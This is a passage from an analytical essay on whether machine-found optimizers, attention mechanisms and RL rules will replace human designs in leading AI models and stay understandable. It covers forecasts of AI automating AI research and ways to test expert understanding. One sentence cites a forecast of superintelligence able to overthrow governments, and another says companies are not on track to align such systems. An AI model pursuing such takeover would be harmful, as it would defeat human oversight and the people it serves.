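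A kernel takes seconds to time at full size, so p is close to 1 and the tests use almost no compute. Even the 1% that AlphaEvolve cut from Gemini's training time was worth having. VeLO is at the other extreme, because its meta-training took 4,000 TPU-months. If it had doubled the speed of everything it trained, it would have had to replace 8,000 TPU-months of ordinary training to break even. For an optimizer that an agent rewrites during a single run, n is 1, and the savings from that run have to cover the agent's cost. This is feasible when the agent is cheap, as in OPAL's largest reported image run, where the agent cost little more than 1% as much as the GPUs.

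Better language models change this calculation mainly by reducing the number of candidates to test. *FrugalEvo* (2026) reports that calls to the language model are often the largest expense in searches for optimization programs. In AI design, the training runs usually cost far more. Xing and colleagues count two operations per active weight for each token a language model processes, and training takes about six. A proposal of 27,000 tokens, typical of the runs that Oved and colleagues analysed, would take a model with 100 billion active weights about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations. Training a candidate with 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰, more than 20,000 times as many. An agent could therefore use a thousand times as many tokens on each proposal and add less than 5% to the total computation. If the extra tokens helped it choose better candidates, the search could take much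 less computation without any improvement in the tests.

### Why the adopted designs are readable

The simplest reason these designs are readable is that people asked for readable designs. The searches behind Swish, Primer and Lion could return only formulas or programs, so their results are not evidence that the best possible design is readable.

A second reason is that language models learned to program from code that people wrote for other people, and they tend to produce similar code. Xing and colleagues call these tendencies "code priors" and contrast them with the blind mutations of older evolutionary searches.

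Short rules also tend to transfer better. In the search that found Swish, complicated formulas did worse than simple ones, and the learning algorithm that AlphaEvolve found for games did better on new games after researchers removed some of its parts. Every extra constant gives a search another way to fit the quirks of its small tests. DiscoRL is an important exception because it is a neural network and still transferred to unfamiliar games. Its meta-training covered dozens of different games, so exploiting the quirks of any one game helped less. Varied training may substitute for simplicity, but it takes much more compute.

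Engineers who have to keep a system running also have reason to prefer readable designs. When the loss suddenly jumps in an expensive run, someone has to find out whether the optimizer, the data or a broken chip is to blame, and that is much easier with a four-line optimizer. Novikov and colleagues gave similar reasons for running Google's data centres on AlphaEvolve's formula instead of a neural network. The adoption column therefore partly reflects what engineers are willing to accept, and an opaque design might be missing from it even if it is better.

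### Pressures towards designs nobody understands

Engineers will give up readability for large enough gains in performance. Nobody can read a language model's weights the way an expert reads a program, but engineers have accepted this because such models have produced better results for more than a decade. A training rule stored in weights could outcompete readable rules for the same reason. DiscoRL's learned rule has already beaten human-designed ones on games, and symbolic distillation works poorly on rules of that size.

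If a company's agents make enough changes, it could also end up with a training recipe that nobody understands as a whole, even if each change is readable. Karpathy's agent found about 20 helpful edits in two days. An expert can follow each of them, but their combined effect is harder to predict. When Gundlach and colleagues tested a set of human improvements together, efficiency rose by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Twenty edits form 190 pairs that might interact, and a thousand form almost 500,000.

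People are also less likely to understand designs made for a single run, because hardly anyone has a reason to read an updater that will be obsolete when the run ends, even if it is readable.

### What happened after AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A recent episode in theoretical computer science shows how fast people can digest a machine-found result under good conditions. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of values for n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each on three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, held that every algorithm for it needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. Many other results assumed this. In the last week of October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations found by AI. OpenAI's algorithm takes time

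(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

where m is the number of conditions and O( ) leaves out constant factors. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for large enough n the exponent is smaller than cn, whatever c is.

Simpler proofs followed within days. That Wednesday, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted versions meant to be simple rather than to give the fastest algorithm. A month later, according to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026), Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained. The main ideas were their own, but they used ChatGPT extensively to explore definitions and turn sketches into proofs, so AI can also help people understand what AI has found.

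Human proofs often start out messy too, and a mathematician can read one without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student in 1985 checking every step of a new proof by Johan Håstad. When an adviser asked for the intuition behind it, Fortnow "had nothing", and understood the result properly only years later, after helping to write a different proof.

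The mathematician Terence Tao is much more critical of how AI companies handle such results. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration in which 25 Fields Medal winners argue that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding and that mass-producing answers could damage the field. *Terence Tao Calls Big Tech's AI Math Proofs 'Toxic Waste'* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tao said in late November that AI models produce answers without understanding and can't explain their own proofs. He thinks the companies do only "minimal cleanup" before releasing them.

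Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding matters in practice because people who lack it can't work out which answers they need. The same applies to training methods. An engineer who knows only that a rule lowered the loss in last year's models has little idea what to change when it stops working.

People also had an unusually good chance of understanding the refutation, because the hypothesis was famous and leading theorists started work on the proof at once. Even so, when Anthropic posted its own version, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the label on the paper's page listed the level of human understanding as "some parts". Most of the hundreds of other papers OpenAI had released earlier that month are unlikely to get as much attention, and so are most of the edits an agent makes to a training script.

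Proofs are easier to simplify than training methods, too. After shortening a proof, a person can check that each step still follows, and a computer can confirm it. Testing a shortened optimizer means training models again, and a convincing test at full size takes as much compute as a full run. When the rule is stored in trained weights, there isn't even a written argument to start from.

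## Forecasts and how to test them

People often conflate three predictions. The first is that AI systems will do most AI research. The second is that machine-found designs will outperform human ones and replace them in leading models. The third, and boldest, is that people will be unable to understand the winning designs.

None of these outcomes guarantees another. AI agents could take over most research and use it to improve data, kernels and settings, while the transformer and Muon stay in use. A machine-found design could win but be a short formula like Lion, or it could win while people still ran the research, as they did for Lion and DiscoRL.

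If AI agents do nearly all the research, then by definition they will find nearly every new design. It would still be uncertain whether any of these designs improves on the transformer or Muon enough to displace it.

### When AI might take over AI research

The most detailed forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will exist. This is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters think this will likely happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

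Their main evidence is METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speedup at Anthropic and its guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. They put AI's contribution at a factor of 1.7, since 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Across METR's plausible range for the total speedup, the same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.4.

The group then extrapolated in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
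|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 (median) |
| Recent growth in research taste, the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's speedup of research per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

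The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them use data from the same company. Most of the simple methods also ignore the speedup from further automation, so their dates could be too late. But staff may overestimate how much AI helps them.

These forecasts also change quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) covered an earlier milestone, AI that a company would rather keep than its whole staff of software engineers. Forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single update. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead hardly changed their dates in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). At that point, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, a speedup of 1.7 by November had less than a 4% chance. Either progress was much faster than the model predicted or METR's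 estimate is too high, and the group has no firm explanation of where the model went wrong.

Patel (2026) reaches a similar view by a different argument in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel's main analogy is mathematics, where AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel answers that AI solved the prize problem without those abilities, and that AI companies need them less than mathematicians do.

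Patel also cites company figures. According to Anthropic, Claude "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, use of coding agents by the researchers who used AI most rose from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 in one summer. These figures measure how much work people delegate to agents, and an agent could lead a lot of routine work without inventing a training method.

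Some other forecasts have equally short timelines. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Patel's summary of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's view, which gives a one in three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year if nothing slows down.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about how likely a "software-only singularity" is. In this scenario, the supply of computing power and real-world data stays roughly fixed, but better AI uses those resources more efficiently to produce still better AI, and the loop runs for many orders of magnitude before it stops. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20% chance over the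 next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research but give no date. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones, so forecasts that extrapolate from the easily checked tasks could be too early. They plan to repeat their open-ended tests regularly with newer models, which would show whether the gap is closing.

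### What these forecasts imply about designs

None of these forecasters gives a probability that machine-found designs will replace human ones, or that people will fail to understand the machine-found ones. But their arguments are relevant to both questions.

A Superhuman AI Researcher would have to be good at choosing what to try; otherwise a company would want to keep at least a few people to do it. Lifland and colleagues' forecast therefore comes close to implying that machines will find the best new methods from about 2028. It implies very little about whether people could understand those methods. The group also warns that companies are not on track to align such a system, but that is a separate problem, because engineers could understand every line of an optimizer and still train a model with bad goals.

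Patel's argument supports machine-found designs more directly. Mathematicians value theories much more than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mostly want recipes that train smarter models, so testing thousands of ideas one after another would be enormously valuable to them. Patel's example is the transformer, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented two years earlier. Many researchers had already noticed that attention made training easier to parallelize and helped carry information across long texts. If important designs are mostly combinations of known ideas, persistent agents should find more of them.

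The analogy is weakest on evaluation, because a small test of a training method is much less reliable than a proof checker.

The same example suggests that people could read the winning designs but might not know why they work. As Patel notes, deep learning has advanced for about 15 years without much new theory, so a company with a recipe that works has little reason to pay for a theory that explains it.

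If Erdil is right that computing power and data hold research back, new designs will arrive gradually and researchers will have more time to study each one. In a software-only singularity as Erdil describes it, ten years of progress might take six months. Researchers would have to explain designs 20 times as fast as they do now to keep up.

Kapoor and colleagues describe AI as improving faster at easily checked tasks than at open-ended ones. Scoring a design is often easily checked, but explaining it is open-ended. If this continues, agents will produce winning designs faster than good explanations of them. Kapoor and colleagues don't make this prediction, and it would fail if agents became good at explaining.

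### Direct forecasts of machine-found designs

Few people have directly forecast the success of machine-found designs, and those who have mostly work on them. In 2019, when architectures found by search held the best published results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Clune thought it reasonable to assume that architecture search would replace design by hand in "the years and decades to come". Clune also expected that fully learned systems would eventually overtake hand-built ones and then rapidly pull far ahead. Seven years later, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell, the main parts of leading language models are still human designs, but Clune's forecast allowed for decades and could still prove correct.

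The DiscoRL team made a narrower forecast in two versions, one stronger than the other. On their project page, Oh and colleagues write that automated methods may in the future lead the design of reinforcement learning algorithms. In the abstract of *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, they write that this "may soon" happen for the algorithms that advanced AI will require. Neither version gives a date or a probability, so it is hard to say what would count against it.

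Forecasts about understanding are rarer still. Clune expected a machine that people do not understand, but he meant a complete general AI, not an optimizer or a layer. He also described how people might come to understand such machines. An AI-generating algorithm would produce many different general AIs, and comparing them might make it easy to tell the necessary parts from the incidental ones. Researchers have already done something similar on a small scale by looking for code that recurred in separate AutoML-Zero runs.

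### The Rush–Frankle wager

The AI researchers Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle have a bet on whether, on 1 January 2027, a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the best results on most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing.

Forecasters have disagreed widely about whether transformers will remain state-of-the-art in natural language processing. Traders on *Is attention all you need?*, a market on the play-money prediction site Manifold, put the chance at 64% in April 2026. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the forecast for *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) rose from 90% in February 2025, with 16 people taking part, to 98% by that autumn, with 19.

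Some of the disagreement may come from the wording. Traders on Manifold asked whether a mixture of experts (a model that uses only some of its weights for each token) counts as a transformer, and whether a hybrid such as Jamba does. One trader reported Rush's answer that a mixture of experts is a transformer as long as its experts are. Hybrids are harder to classify because some, such as LFM2, use attention in only a few layers.

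Whichever side wins the bet, we will learn almost nothing about machine-found designs. Mamba could have beaten the transformer, but people designed Mamba too. If an agent designed a much better arrangement of attention layers, the bet would count that as a win for the transformer. One Manifold trader gave up a bet against transformers because they expected researchers to turn from architectures to training methods such as GRPO. If that is right, the most important machine-found designs may be training methods, which the bet doesn't cover.

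Smaller markets have the same limitation. In *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, ten traders gave a 63% chance that the model would have a transformer-like architecture. The market's creator will pick the model and decide the result. In *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?*, three traders gave a 46% chance of yes. A yes requires an architecture that is meaningfully different from the transformer and significantly better in some way, but that architecture could come from humans or AI.

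### A forecast built from steps

Without good direct forecasts, one can split the prediction into steps and estimate each. Let W be the event that, by the end of 2030, a leading language model uses a machine-found optimizer, attention mechanism or reinforcement learning rule that beat the best human one. Let A be the event that AI does most AI research by the end of 2028. W can happen with or without A, so

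P(W) = P(A) · P(W | A) + P(not A) · P(W | not A)

where P(W | A) is the probability of W if A happens. The probabilities below are invented to show the method. They assume a 60% chance of A, and each row assumes that the rows above it have come true.

| Step | If AI does most AI research | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A machine-found design beats a tuned human rival in small models | 95% | 80% |
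| It keeps its lead at large scale | 85% | 60% |
| A leading developer adopts it | 85% | 50% |
| Experts still can't explain it after a year | 40% | 20% |

Multiplying the first three rows gives 69% in one column and 24% in the other. The chance of W is then 0.6 · 0.69 + 0.4 · 0.24, or about 51%. Including the last row lowers the total to 18%, the chance of a winning design that experts can't explain.

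With these numbers, the date at which AI takes over research matters less than the 40% in the last row. Raising the chance of A from 60% to 90% increases the 18% to only 25%, while raising the 40% to 80% increases the 18% to 35%. Forecasters have written a great deal about A but almost nothing about the last row.

A common mistake with this method is to use the average adoption rate in the third row. A design that has kept its lead at large scale is far more likely to be adopted than an average design, so the average rate would make the answer much too low. A chain can also leave out other routes to the same result. For instance, companies might adopt hundreds of edits that are each readable but that nobody understands in combination, without any single design passing all four steps.

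### Questions with a date, a baseline and a scale

Each step needs a question that strangers could settle in the same way. These are possible versions:

| Step | Question | Date | Human baseline | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does the research | On at least 10 of 20 post-training problems, do agents without internet access match the gain from the best human method? | End of 2027 | Methods published after the agents' training data ends | 3,000 GPU-hours per problem |
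| The design wins and keeps its lead | Does a machine-found optimizer reach the same loss in at least 10% less time on the same chips? | End of 2027 | Muon, with an equal tuning budget | 1 and 8 billion weights, three runs each |
| Developers adopt it | Do at least three of the ten best open-weight models use a machine-found optimizer, attention mechanism or reinforcement learning rule? | End of 2029 | The human methods in use at the end of 2026 | Released models |
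| People don't understand it | Do experts predict the effects of changes to it clearly worse than for human designs? | One year after adoption | Muon and GRPO | Models small enough to retrain many times |

The AI Futures Project's definition is clear but hard to observe, because no company will dismiss all its researchers to test it. The question in the first row replaces it with something measurable. InnovationEval is the only such problem tried so far, and the better of the first two agents got at most 35% of the human gain. Since automatic scores favour agents, a second version should have experts judge open-ended work without knowing who did it. METR's November update suggests that the two versions could give quite different answers.

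For the optimizer, the question should also require the lead at 8 billion weights to be at least half the lead at 1 billion. Otherwise an optimizer could pass even though its advantage was disappearing as models grew. Measuring training time instead of steps accounts for optimizers that make more progress per step but take longer to run each one.

Forecasts about adoption also need a rule for what counts as machine-found, since a design can contain a machine-found part that adds little, as SwiGLU does. One could count a design only if a program or agent proposed the mechanism before any person published it, and if removing that mechanism loses at least half of the improvement. SwiGLU would fail this test. Open-weight models are the easiest to check because anyone can see their architecture, but their developers may not disclose the optimizer. Counting undisclosed optimizers as not machine-found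 would make the question easier to settle but would somewhat underestimate adoption.

### Testing whether experts understand a design

A good explanation of a design should help an expert predict what happens when the design changes. The most direct test is to give experts a design, let them study it, and ask them to predict how much worse training will go without each part. Another team then removes the parts one at a time and retrains the model. The experts must not see these results before they make their predictions.

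One way to score their predictions is

skill = 1 − (experts' squared error) / (squared error of the average guess)

The average guess gives every part the same effect, the average of the true effects. A skill of 1 means the experts predicted perfectly, and 0 means they did no better than the average guess. Suppose removing three parts, one at a time, raises the loss by 0.10, 0.02 and 0. The average guess is 0.04 for each part, with a total squared error of 0.0056. Experts who predicted 0.08, 0.03 and 0.01 would have a total squared error of 0.0006 and a skill of 0.89.

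Reading the code isn't enough, because an algorithm's name can mislead. An expert who trusted the name of Volatility-Adaptive Discounted CFR (VAD-CFR), which AlphaEvolve designed for games, would have overrated its adjustment for volatile regrets. The experts should therefore also predict results in new settings, such as larger batches, longer runs or unfamiliar games. Someone can learn from past experiments which parts usually matter without knowing why, but that knowledge is less useful in new settings.

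Rules like DiscoRL's have no lines of code to delete, so experts could instead predict what happens when someone blanks out an input, resets the rule's memory or multiplies the rewards by a constant. Luo's experiments on Disco103 already included several such changes. It would be good evidence of understanding if an expert predicted beforehand that memory resets would matter in the paddle game but not in the simplified Breakout.

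Human designs need the same test, because people don't fully understand those either. If experts score 0.3 on a machine-found optimizer and 0.35 on Muon, the machine-found one may be only slightly harder to understand. The comparison is fair only if the experts have had similar time with each design and the designs have a similar number of parts. Experts have already had two years and many published studies to learn about Muon.

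The results are harder to interpret if experts use AI help, so experts could take the test with and without an AI assistant, and the assistant could also take it alone. If the assistant scores 0.9 alone and the experts score 0.9 only when they copy its answers, only the assistant can predict the design's behaviour. If the experts still do well on new changes after the assistant is removed, they have learned something from it.

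A low score after a month would mean only that nobody understands the design yet. Reddi and colleagues reported the error in Adam's proof more than three years after Adam came out. The claim that a design is beyond human understanding would have support only if experts kept failing to understand it for several years while making progress on human designs of similar complexity. Nobody could settle that claim by the end of 2027, whatever AI researchers can do by then.
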